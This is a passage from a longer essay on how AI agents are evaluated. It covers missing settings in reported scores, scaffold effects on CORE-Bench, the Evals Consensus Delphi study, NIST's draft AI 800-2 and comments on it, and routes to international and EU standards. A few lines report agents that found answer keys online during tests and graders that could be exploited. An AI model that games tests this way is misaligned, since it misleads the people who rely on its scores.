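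For 180 pairs with results from both the developer and an outside body, the developers' entries filled in 0.0 per cent of the basic fields. The outside bodies' entries did better but still filled in only 16.6 per cent. Part of the difference may come from how results reach the database. A harness log includes the settings, but a score copied from a launch announcement does not, even if the developer has published them elsewhere. A buyer who reads only the announcement would still not see them.

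The lack of outside checks matters especially for agents. Developers were the only source for 15.1 per cent of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8 per cent on safety benchmarks.

Poor disclosure doesn't necessarily mean inflated scores. When Epoch AI reran GPQA on leading models released between 2023 and 2025, most developers' scores were close to its own. One exception was in 2024, when Anthropic claimed 65 per cent for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Epoch AI measured 55. Epoch AI suspected that the settings differed but couldn't find the exact cause, because evaluators often don't report their settings. Agent evaluations have many more settings than a static test like GPQA, so developers have more opportunities to choose favourable ones.

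A common report format makes gaps visible, but people still have to decide which ones are acceptable. Expert surveys and draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, aim to settle which practices evaluators should follow. Some gaps are deliberate. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), favours openness by default, including about an evaluator's ties to the developer. But it advises evaluators to withhold dangerous material, methods for defeating safeguards and a large share of the test items. It also warns that overly rigid standards may encourage gaming.

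### When a standard scaffold understates an agent

The most serious objection to standard tests is that an agent may do badly because the evaluator chose the wrong scaffold. HAL ran into this problem with CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Claude Opus 4.5's score on it rose from 42 to 95 per cent, and HAL's account, unlike Anthropic's, separates the effect of the new scaffold from that of the repaired grading. Kapoor reported for HAL in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (December 2025) that switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, raised the score to 78 per cent. Correcting the grading and removing one impossible task added the other 17 points.

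The scores before those corrections show how much the scaffold affected the ranking:

| Model | HAL's standard scaffold | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

When Claude Code replaced the standard scaffold, Opus 4.1 went from first to last and Opus 4.5 from third to first. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's drop amounts to four tasks and may be chance, but Opus 4.5's rise is far too large to be chance. Opus 4.5 also cost less to run with Claude Code, at $87 compared with $169 for the standard scaffold, according to HAL's results pages *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

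Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that the standard scaffold's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. If the first explanation is right, developers have an advantage that outside scaffold builders can't match, because only developers can train the model to work with the scaffold.

But a developer's own scaffold isn't always better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with their developers' own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. It measured each agent's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, in human working time. Neither product seemed to outperform METR's default scaffolds, one of which simply lets the agent act, see the result and repeat. Since Opus 4.5 appears in both studies, the CORE-Bench gap may have come more from HAL's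 particular scaffold, or from the tasks, than from standard scaffolds in general.

The objection also doesn't apply to a common harness as such, since HAL's harness can run many scaffolds and its records show the effect of each one. After the CORE-Bench result, the HAL team considered looking for scaffolds that suit particular models and asking the community for suggestions. That would reduce the risk of understating an agent, but it would bring back the risk, which Epoch AI warns about, that adjusting the set-up for each model can turn into tuning for the test. Developers have the most time and money to do that.

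One answer is to treat the model and scaffold as a single entry, as Snorkel AI does on a 2026 leaderboard for code quality. The leaderboard lists the model, scaffold, effort setting and software version of each run. On the strictest measure, GPT-6 Astra with Codex passed 14.8 per cent of the checkpoints at medium effort and 16.3 per cent at very high effort, which cost nearly three times as much per checkpoint. The leaderboard also shows that the runs used different versions of Codex, so readers can see that this small gap can't be attributed to effort alone.

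The essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors test each model with both the developer's tools and a standard set-up, and publish both scores. This would cost more, but a company buying the finished product needs the first score, while one that plans to build its own agent around the model learns more from the second. If the standard score is much lower, the buyer should find out whether the model depends on its developer's tools or the auditor used a poor standard set-up.

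## How structured surveys find agreement among experts

A public database can show that a developer never reported an agent's time limit, but not whether evaluators think it should have. Papers on evaluation contain hundreds of recommendations, some of which conflict. A Delphi study is one way to find out which ones experts agree on. Experts rate a list of proposals anonymously, see how the others answered, and may then change their ratings in the next round. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the method during the Cold War, and medical researchers now often use it to write guidelines.

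In 2026 a project called Evals Consensus ran a Delphi study on AI evaluation. The newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Tidler and colleagues, 2026) described the project as a preregistered protocol, meaning that the organisers set down their plan before collecting answers. The study had two rounds and 121 participants in four groups: academics and civil society; AI companies; auditors and other third-party evaluators; and government institutes and regulators. The participants reached consensus on 27 of 32 practices and 73 of 109 more detailed sub-items.

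### Who writes the list

Participants in a Delphi study mostly rate items on a prepared list, so whoever compiles it has a lot of influence over the result. Reuel and colleagues compiled the list for this study from the 730 recommendations in their review of 52 papers. One of those colleagues, David Manheim, is the project's head of methodology, according to the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*.

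Two reviewers sorted the recommendations by stage, purpose and several other features, using rules that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, had drafted and a researcher had substantially edited. The reviewers agreed very closely, with kappas between 0.865 and 0.895 on the features that allowed only one label. The team then compared the material with seven published frameworks, drafted 11 categories and asked experts for comments. It ended up with 32 practices in five stages, from design to publication.

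Experts had already influenced the list by suggesting 27 of the 748 documents the team began with. All 27 passed the first screening, compared with 42 of the 612 from a large preprint archive, so the share suggested by experts rose from under 4 per cent to 26 per cent. Experts tend to suggest relevant papers, so this is to be expected. But these experts were people and organisations already involved in writing evaluation standards, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' suggestions may have favoured well-known work.

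The final 52 papers include a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, along with government documents and earlier papers by Manheim and Reuel. Half came from the United States. The reviewers excluded one Chinese paper because they couldn't read the original. A practice that only outsiders care about had less chance of reaching the panel, though none of this looks like an attempt to favour anyone.

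### Choosing a panel and asking it again

Evals Consensus let people nominate themselves on its website. An open call can reach experts the organisers don't know, but it also attracts people with strong views and time to spare, and a company could encourage its staff to sign up. The alternative is to invite a known group. *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026), a medical Delphi study, invited everyone who had attended a preparatory meeting. This prevents groups from organising people to volunteer, but it makes the panel depend on who came to the meeting.

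Anonymity lets a junior auditor disagree with a famous professor without embarrassment. It also makes it harder to see who has a financial interest in an answer, which is a good reason to publish each group's results separately.

After the first round, the organisers tell the participants what the others thought. In the thrombectomy study, they gave only the percentage who agreed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, supplied histograms of the ratings, the experts' written reasons and summaries of those reasons. The second method is more work for everyone, but it seems much better. Dissenters who see only a percentage learn just that they are outnumbered. If participants can read each other's reasons, either side might change its mind.

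People may not change their minds much in either case. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 87.8 per cent of individual ratings stayed the same between the second and third rounds. The panel had agreed on 29 of 48 items by the second round, and the third added only two more, after the organisers had given concrete examples. The experts may have thought carefully the first time, or they may not have bothered to think again. In either event, a further round doesn't guarantee convergence.

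Agreement can also rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 68 of 100 experts approve of a practice in the first round, and 20 of the 32 who disapprove drop out in annoyance. Approval rises to 68 out of 80, or 85 per cent. Organisers should therefore report how many people from each group dropped out and how they had voted.

### What counts as consensus

Delphi studies define consensus in very different ways. The thrombectomy study set the threshold at 80 per cent agreement and removed each question from later rounds once it reached that level. This saved the panel time, but nobody could reopen a question if later discussion revealed a problem.

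The study of AI risks used a more complicated rule to define consensus on its five-point ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. At least 90 per cent of the answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60 per cent exactly on it. Suppose 20 experts rate how responsible AI developers are for some risk. Thirteen choose 4, three choose 5, two choose 3 and two choose 1. The median is 4, with 65 per cent of the answers on it and 90 per cent within one point, so there is consensus. If two of the experts who chose 4 switch to 5, only 55 per cent are on the median and there is no longer consensus, even though the panel now rates developers as more responsible on average.

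This rule measures how close the experts' answers are to one another, which suits a study of whether they see a risk in the same way. It would be a poor rule for choosing recommended practices, because a panel that unanimously thought a practice useless would also have reached consensus. Organisers choosing practices need a rule based on approval, and they should set it before they see the answers. Otherwise, they could pass a practice with 72 per cent approval by setting the threshold at 70 per cent, or reject it by setting the threshold at 80.

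### Stopping one group from outvoting another

With several groups on the panel, the organisers also have to decide how to combine them. These approval rates for a practice are invented:

| Group | Approval |
|---|---|
| Academics and civil society | 85% |
| AI companies | 45% |
| Auditors and third-party evaluators | 60% |
| Government institutes and regulators | 90% |
| Average of the four groups | 70% |

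The practice passes if the only rule is that the average must reach 70 per cent, but it fails if every group must also reach 50 per cent, because the AI companies fall below that.

A third option is to ignore the groups and pool all the votes, but then the result depends on how many people from each group take part. With 40 academics and 20 people from each of the other groups, overall approval is 73 per cent. With 50 company employees, 20 academics and 15 people from each of the remaining groups, it is 62 per cent, although opinion within each group is the same. This is a real danger with an open call, because a group can send more people. Requiring a minimum level of approval within every group removes that advantage, unless the extra people can join another group. For example, a consultant who works mainly for developers might reasonably sign up as an auditor.

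The minimum also stops outsiders from outvoting developers. This brings the result closer to formal consensus, which sustained opposition from an important group can block. Developers know things that others don't about what an evaluation costs and which details are safe to publish, so a practice that most of them reject may be impractical.

But the minimum gives developers a veto. In the panel with 20 company employees, nine of them approve and 11 object, so 11 people out of 100 can block the practice. If one objector approved instead, the group would reach 50 per cent and the practice would pass.

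Every group has this veto, but it is most useful to those who are content with current habits, because when a practice is rejected, evaluators carry on as before and the developer usually decides what to disclose. Auditors can use their veto to keep a weak practice off the list, but not to get a strong one on. Over a long list, the practices that survive will tend to be those that developers find easy to adopt or harmless.

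I still prefer the minimum to a simple average, provided that the organisers publish each group's vote. A regulator who sees votes of 85, 45, 60 and 90 knows who objected and can ask the companies why, but would learn almost nothing from "no consensus" alone.

### Where the experts agreed and where they split

The Evals Consensus participants accepted 84 per cent of the practices but only 67 per cent of the sub-items. General statements are easier to accept than specific ones. For example, the first practice is to explain clearly who had a role in the evaluation. Few people could object to its sub-item on stating who built and ran the evaluation, but another asks for the social, cultural and political background that may have affected the designers' choices, which is much more contentious. The sub-items also determine how much work a practice involves, so the 67 per cent is probably the better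 guide to how much the experts agree on.

The groups differed most over pre-run checks that outsiders can verify. As Reuel and colleagues list it, this practice has three parts, all of which come after the evaluation is built but before anyone uses it:

- The evaluators publicly register their hypotheses, methods and criteria for decisions.
- They check that the tasks, code and metrics are ready and match the plan.
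- They record how well they expect the system to do compared with a baseline.

The first part matters because a developer that picks the measure after seeing the results could advertise a pass@2 of 100 per cent instead of a pass^2 of 50 per cent. If it had registered pass^2 beforehand, outsiders would notice the switch. Registration also makes it harder to test several versions of an agent and report only the best one, although a developer could still register several plans and not disclose the failures. Another item on the list addresses this by covering model versions that the evaluators tested but did not report.

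Some objections to public registration are reasonable. It takes time during a hurried product launch, and a plan might reveal an unreleased product or the details of a dangerous test. Evaluators also learn things while running an agent that they couldn't have planned for. But a developer that only wants to keep its options open can raise the same objections, and readers can't tell from a vote which motive was behind it.

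Confidentiality at least has a technical solution, which is also on the list. The evaluators can keep their plan private and publish only its hash, a short code computed from the file. The hash doesn't reveal the plan, but if the evaluators publish the plan later, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the file hasn't changed. A company that rejected even this would have a harder time citing trade secrets as its reason.

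### How well the list fits agents

Reuel and colleagues left agent testing out of their review because its methods were still too new. They expect most of their recommendations to apply to agents anyway, and many clearly do. Evaluators should record the scaffold settings, tool versions, and any failures and retries. They should also explain how the tested system differs from the one customers will use. Both practices would have helped Moghadasi and Ghaderi with their two conflicting reports.

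The list is weaker on problems that arise because an agent acts on its surroundings. No sub-item covers whether each attempt starts from a clean environment. The item on contamination covers what a model saw before the test, but some agents have found the answer key online during the test. Evaluators are supposed to look for ways to exploit the scoring, which includes such cases in principle, but the list gives no guidance on where to look.

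Baselines illustrate the difference. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist team found that an agent that does nothing scores 38 per cent on τ-bench's airline tasks. The list suggests comparing a system with humans, earlier models or random behaviour. Somebody who followed it faithfully could miss this fault, one of the benchmark's worst, because an agent that made random tool calls would probably damage the bookings and score close to zero, so the grader would look sound.

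The gap comes from the literature behind the list. Of the 730 recommendations, 44 per cent concerned reporting and transparency and only 2 per cent instrumentation, which covers tools, logging and technical set-up. That balance isn't sensible for agents, whose scores can depend heavily on the scaffold and the computer, though it may be for a multiple-choice test. A second Delphi study that began with agent evaluations would probably produce a rather different list.

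### Precedents in medicine

Medical researchers have used Delphi panels for similar problems. One panel considered how to test robots, with and without AI, for mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure in which a doctor guides a catheter through the arteries to remove a blood clot from the brain. One measure it discussed was the success rate, the number of times the robot reaches its target in a given number of trials. This is essentially a benchmark score, and the panel had to settle the same kind of details as the builders of an agent benchmark.

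In medical imaging, the Metrics Reloaded project used a Delphi process to produce guidance on choosing the right metric for a task. A common metric, the Dice score, measures how well the area that a program marks on a scan overlaps with the area that an expert marked:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (program's area + expert's area)

Suppose a scan shows a large tumour of 980 pixels and a small one of 20. A program that marks the large tumour perfectly but misses the small one scores 2 × 980 / (980 + 1,000), or about 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. A doctor who wants to find every tumour needs a metric that counts tumours, and a panel that includes clinicians can recommend one in its guidance. An average success rate can similarly hide an agent's rare but serious mistakes.

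The Evals Consensus list also drew on medical work. The 52 papers include TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting models that predict patients' outcomes. New medical guidelines for AI are still appearing, such as *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (IMPACT Group, 2026), which, according to its title, went through "multinational consensus validation".

A guideline changes practice only if people follow it, and voluntary documentation in AI has a discouraging record. Reuel and colleagues note that AI evaluators have not widely adopted earlier forms and checklists, which take a lot of effort to fill in and often duplicate one another. When they compared public records with the reporting fields derived from their framework, the median benchmark had only 10.7 per cent of the documentation those fields call for. Some of the missing documentation may exist in places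 their software didn't search.

That figure could still be a useful baseline. If the same measurement in two years shows a clear rise, especially for the practices the experts accepted and not for those they rejected, the study probably had some effect. If the figure rises for accepted and rejected practices alike, better software for collecting records is a more likely explanation.

### Can experts agree and be wrong?

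The main objection to a Delphi study is that experts can agree and still be wrong. The panel's votes record what experts believe makes a good evaluation, but only experiments or experience can show whether those beliefs are right. Experts who trained in the same field and read the same papers may well share the same mistakes.

Shared mistakes also reduce the value of a large panel. Suppose the experts' ratings all have the same amount of error, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. Averaging the ratings of n experts is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

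n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 121 experts have a modest correlation of 0.1, the group provides about as much information as nine independent experts. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be zero for people who work on the same subject.

Careful agreement has been wrong before. OpenAI's audit, for example, found serious faults in 82 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that programmers had approved. Experts also commonly recommend keeping some test items secret, yet according to Tidler and colleagues, an analysis of 60 language model benchmarks found that private test sets gave no reliable protection against saturation. Private test sets are still useful, since they mainly protect against memorisation and a benchmark can also become saturated because models have improved, but they may do less than people expect.

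"Validation" by consensus usually means content validity, the judgement of experts that a list covers the right subjects and leaves out irrelevant ones. This judgement is useful, but it is much easier to obtain than evidence that evaluations based on the list predict how an agent will behave at work.

The objection is much stronger against practices meant to make a test more accurate, such as a particular way of training graders, than against practices that only require disclosure. Nobody needs an experiment to justify asking for an agent's time limit, because readers can't compare two scores without it. Much of the benefit of disclosure also comes from everyone reporting the same things, which requires agreement.

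The best reply to the objection is that evaluators who fall short of an agreed minimum are expected to explain why. Several items on the list are already worded this way. For instance, evaluators should provide what others need to repeat the test "or explain reproducibility constraints". At present a developer can leave out the cost of a run or the number of attempts, and a reader can't tell whether it had a reason. Once most experts, including those at AI companies, have accepted that evaluators should report such things, leaving them out becomes harder to defend. An agreed minimum can have this effect even if some of the practices on it later turn out to be of little use.

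A minimum also has drawbacks. A large developer can assign staff to 73 sub-items, but a university group with two researchers may find them a serious burden. The list could then leave more of the evaluation to developers, which would work against its aim of improving evaluation. Developers might also treat the list as all they have to do. Reuel and colleagues try to avoid overburdening small groups by accepting partly completed records, but this also makes it easier to skip the awkward parts.

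Experts who agree on how to report a test may still disagree about which tests to run. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, build consensus on the choice of tests too, partly because the EU's AI Act doesn't define the "state of the art" in evaluation. The process could also reveal gaps, such as a biological risk for which no existing test has experts' support. But a vote on particular benchmarks would give developers far more reason to lobby than a vote on reporting, because each would know which tests its own models do well on.

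Following the list in Evals Consensus and explaining omissions are both voluntary. Buyers can require them by refusing to rely on scores with missing details, and regulators can do so by writing the practices into their rules.

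## How governments and standards bodies write evaluation standards

Laws that call for AI testing seldom specify how to test. Legislators usually leave the method to an agency or a technical committee, since few of them know enough to set details such as how much computing time an AI agent should get. A testing method may therefore go through a government draft, a public consultation, talks between governments and a formal committee before it has any legal effect.

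Running an agent several times on each task is one practice that has started along this route. Suppose two airline agents both succeed in 70 per cent of their attempts at ten tasks. The first always passes the same seven tasks and always fails the other three, while the second has a 70 per cent chance of passing each task on any attempt. If each agent tries each task once, their scores will probably be similar. But if they try each task five times, the first still passes its seven tasks every time, while the second has only about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of passing any given task all five times. An airline could keep the first agent away from the three tasks it can't do, but it couldn't do the same with the second, which can fail at any of them.

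### NIST's draft

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January and invited comments until 31 March. The agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, wrote the draft. The guidance is voluntary and covers language models and agents. It is meant mainly for technical staff at developers, outside evaluators and organisations that use AI.

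The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarises the main advice. Evaluators should write down what they want to measure, whether the benchmark measures it directly or is only a proxy, and how they will use the result. They should also report margins of error and think carefully before giving an agent internet access, because the agent may look up the answers. NIST considers automated benchmarks best suited to structured tasks that a program can check and that don't change over time.

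The draft is rather weak on repeated runs. It lists the number of attempts per task as one setting among many and treats it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. An evaluator who is short of money could follow that advice and still run each task only once.

NIST also separates established practices from "emerging" ones, and asked commenters which were which. Evaluators can more easily justify skipping a practice if it is labelled emerging. The emerging group includes publishing transcripts of what the agent did and measuring worst-case behaviour, both of which could embarrass a developer.

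Developers had some influence before the consultation opened. According to NIST, the draft reflects CAISI's experience of evaluating leading models in partnership with American AI organisations. Working with them is a good way to learn what works, but it also meant the draft started from practices those organisations already shared.

### What commenters wanted

NIST consultations have drawn very different requests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) and the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) both responded to AI 800-2. Seventeen other civil rights and civil society groups signed the Alliance's letter. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry group, commented on an earlier, separate document, NIST's outline for an international standard on AI testing.

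| Commenter | Document | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton University researchers | AI 800-2 | Measure reliability as well as accuracy, at every stage |
| NFHA and 17 other groups | AI 800-2 | Test for discrimination, and build benchmarks for fields such as housing and lending |
| Frontier Model Forum | Outline of the testing standard | Add separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI |

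The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task, and also reworded instructions, rearranged data and simulated faults such as timeouts. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. They also asked NIST to treat transcripts as a precondition for judging safety. Their automated review of τ-bench transcripts found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which the success rates could not show.

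Their evidence also shows that repeating a test doesn't make up for a wrong answer key. An agent that does the right thing will fail all five times and look reliably bad. It will also look overconfident if the evaluator asks how sure it is. When the researchers used a cleaned version of τ-bench, nearly every agent predicted its own failures more accurately. The comment promotes the researchers' own framework, though they have no model to sell.

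NFHA had tried the draft on language models that recommend homes to buyers, to see whether they steered people by race. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. An evaluator could follow every later step perfectly and still miss the steering. The groups therefore want NIST to recommend two tests in fields such as housing. One changes only the buyer's race, or another legally protected characteristic, and checks whether the recommendations change. The other checks whether a system's results are worse for a protected group even if it treats identical requests the same way.

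The trial also revealed practical problems. People who read the raw data found invented details and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. The evaluation also relied on a model for grading, and the provider could withdraw that model at any time. Some of the groups' requests go beyond what AI 800-2 can do. For instance, a voluntary guideline can't "require" monitoring after a product launch, although an agency that adopts it could.

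The Frontier Model Forum argues that general-purpose AI is much harder to specify than a narrow system. A program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays has a limited range of inputs and outputs, so a committee can list what to test. Nobody can write such a list in advance for a model that may turn out to be good at biology or hacking. The Forum suggested an appendix that draws on "these and similar emerging practices", meaning those in its own technical reports. It also asked for separate approaches to models and complete systems, which would help with agents, and for rules on bringing in experts such as virologists.

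The Forum also wants evaluators to consider "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what other tools already make possible. This is reasonable in principle, because withholding a model achieves little if people can do the same harm without it, but the request deserves more suspicion because the result depends on the comparison. If 10 per cent of novices could complete a dangerous task with a search engine, 14 per cent with existing models and 16 per cent with a new one, the new model would add six percentage points compared with the search engine but only two compared with existing models. If every developer measures against the latest rival, a series of small increases could add up to a large one that no single evaluation reports. The Forum's comment mentions both AI and non-AI alternatives but doesn't specify which should be the baseline.

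### No final version yet

As of early December 2026, eight months after comments closed, NIST had not listed a final version of AI 800-2 among the centre's news. The international guidance published in July still cites the January draft. So neither the Princeton and civil rights requests nor any opposition to them has had a visible effect so far.

The agency has since moved on to other drafts. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for building custom assessments of AI systems, including agents. (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.) Comments closed on 6 October. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) covers how to measure uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using AI. "SI" stands for super intelligence. The consultation on this draft opened on 24 November and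 runs to 22 February 2027. CAISI has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

When the final AI 800-2 appears, outsiders may struggle to explain the changes. CAISI said it didn't plan to publish the comments, although they may be subject to public disclosure. The Princeton researchers and NFHA put theirs online, but a company that objected to publishing transcripts didn't have to publish its comments. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires showing that an industry acted to bring about a change, and the comments are the most obvious evidence. NIST evidently can make comments public, because it told contributors to the testing standard that their submissions would become part of the public record.

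### Agreement between governments

American guidance has already influenced other countries. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science consists of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out the results in February 2026. They agreed on eight points:

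- Decide what an evaluation is for before designing it.
- Report methods openly enough for others to repeat the work.
- Test either a model's best performance or its ordinary performance, depending on the purpose.
- Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Describe each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- Support validity with margins of error and realistic scaffolds.
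- Consider different languages and cultures.

It is hard to imagine an evaluator who objects to any of these, much as participants in the Delphi study accepted general practices more readily than detailed ones. The list of questions that the members left open is more informative. By July, three members had published their own answers, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes:

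| Open question in February | A member's answer by July |
|---|---|
| Should evaluators start from a theory of how an ability could lead to harm? | – |
| What comes first when time and money are short? | France: decide what decision the test will inform, then begin with light tests |
| What should evaluators share or withhold? | Canada: share as much as possible, but withhold dangerous details |
| How flexible should report templates be? | – |
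| How should evaluators test whole systems as well as models? | Singapore: build realistic environments, and measure both the outcome and how the system reached it |

The last question matters most for agents, and one institute's answer isn't a common position. In July, at a meeting in Seoul, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also completed its first joint best-practice document. The document is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, and it doesn't cover agent evaluations. It advises evaluators to grade every model in the same way but allows different prompts for different models when the aim is to find each one's best performance. Its advice on repeated runs, which hardly differs from that in NIST's draft, is to choose a number of attempts that balances statistical power against the budget.

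For help with agents, the document refers readers to four other works, including AI 800-2 and the Princeton study. This is somewhat circular, because the network sends evaluators to an unfinished American draft for guidance on agent reliability, which the Princeton researchers had told NIST the draft lacked.

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the February consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts, including AI 800-2, and says that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Other governments may simply have found the American draft useful because it was among the most detailed available. Still, if developers influenced the draft through their work with CAISI, some of that influence has probably reached ten governments without anyone lobbying them.

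The network's next best practices are supposed to give particular attention to agents. None had appeared by early December.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

The United States has a separate programme for agents, which NIST launched on 17 February 2026 in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme aims to help industry lead the development of agent standards and keep American leadership in international bodies, to support open protocols that let agents work with other software, and to fund research on agents' security and identity.

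Evaluation is only a small part of NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which mentions security evaluations that would inform protocols and help consumers compare products. Most of the programme concerns whether agents can connect to other systems safely and prove who they are acting for. An airline, for example, needs to know that an agent cancelling a booking has the customer's permission, but a standard for proving identity wouldn't measure how often the agent cancels the wrong flight.

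"Industry-led" standards are normal in the United States, where policy has long left formal standards to private bodies and government agencies take part alongside companies. The centre's mission is unusual in how closely it ties standards to commercial and national interests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main contact point in the government. Its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad and working for American dominance of international standards. It also evaluates the same companies' models for risks to national security. Its staff may do that honestly and well, but an outsider who wants a strict test that slows down a product launch has a harder case to make there than a company that wants a quick test.

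The slides for Schlenoff's keynote at an ANSI summit list the initiative under February 2026 and add: "No consensus standards yet exist for agents".

### From a zero draft to an international standard

AI 800-2 would remain NIST guidance even in its final form. For a text that could become a formal standard, NIST has a different route, the "zero draft". NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) explains how it works:

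1. NIST publishes an outline and collects comments, in this case until 12 September 2025.
2. It writes a full draft and asks for comments again.
3. It submits the draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in international AI standards.
4. If INCITS/AI agrees, it proposes the project to SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO and the IEC share.
5. If SC 42 accepts, its ordinary consensus process takes over.

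NIST gives up control at the third step, and from then on it expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor to a national delegation. The early public consultation is valuable because anyone can email NIST, whereas taking part in SC 42 means joining a national body and working through years of meetings. But a company that loses an argument during the consultation can raise it again in the committee, where the charity that won it may not be present.

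A draft also needs broad support to become a standard. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Each country has one vote, so a company with offices in many countries can't simply outvote the others, though it can send staff to several national delegations.

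In its proposed testing standard, NIST plans to define terms such as validity and reliability, and to help organisations choose suitable methods. It doesn't intend to prescribe particular methods, because they are changing too fast. That is a sensible reason, since OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified after 18 months and a committee could easily have taken longer than that to standardise it. But two evaluators could then both follow the standard even if one runs each task five times and the other runs it once.

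In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes them and can adopt ISO/IEC texts as European standards. Text from a NIST zero draft could therefore enter the standards for the AI Act through SC 42.

### How a test method gains legal force

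A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and officially listed. Under the AI Act, a company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may use another method, but then it has to show that its method is good enough. Most companies prefer the presumption, so a voluntary standard can be close to compulsory in practice.

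JTC 21's work on high-risk systems doesn't settle how developers should evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models. For those models, the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from around a thousand participants, and it was published in July 2025. Model providers also had separate workshops with the people who led the drafting.

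Signing the code is voluntary, but providers that sign take on specific duties. The third appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. Roughly, the result must reflect what the model can do rather than a flaw in the test, it must hold outside the test, and others must be able to reproduce it. The early version of CVE-Bench would have failed the first requirement because it passed an agent just for writing the word SLEEP.

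This wording still doesn't specify the number of attempts. If the Commission accused a provider of running too few, both sides would look for evidence of accepted practice, probably in AI 800-2 and the network's document. The provider could point out that both documents describe the number of attempts as a matter of balancing cost and uncertainty. If NIST had adopted the Princeton proposal, the Commission would have had the better argument. Voluntary guidance can thus affect a legal dispute in another jurisdiction.

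American law relies more on the government's power as a buyer. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) opens with a law school that almost bought a licence for an AI product whose terms banned any "test or review" of it. The school negotiated the clause away at the last minute. Memos from the White House budget office require federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI under realistic conditions before they use it, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. Agencies may not sign contracts that prevent this testing, as the law school's original terms would have. Someone in the agency who is independent of the project must also review its impact assessment.

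These rules apply only to the government's own use of AI, and the administration can rewrite a memo much more easily than Congress can change a law. In 2025 it replaced the categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI with the single high-impact category, although Ho and colleagues find that much of the testing regime survived. CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation during procurement. If purchasing officials ask for results that follow AI 800-2, vendors will have a strong reason to comply, whatever the document's formal status.

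The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) warns that evaluation results increasingly feed into certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to write for the people who use the results in these ways. An insurer that sets premiums by a benchmark score, for example, needs guidelines that non-specialists can interpret.

### Who takes part

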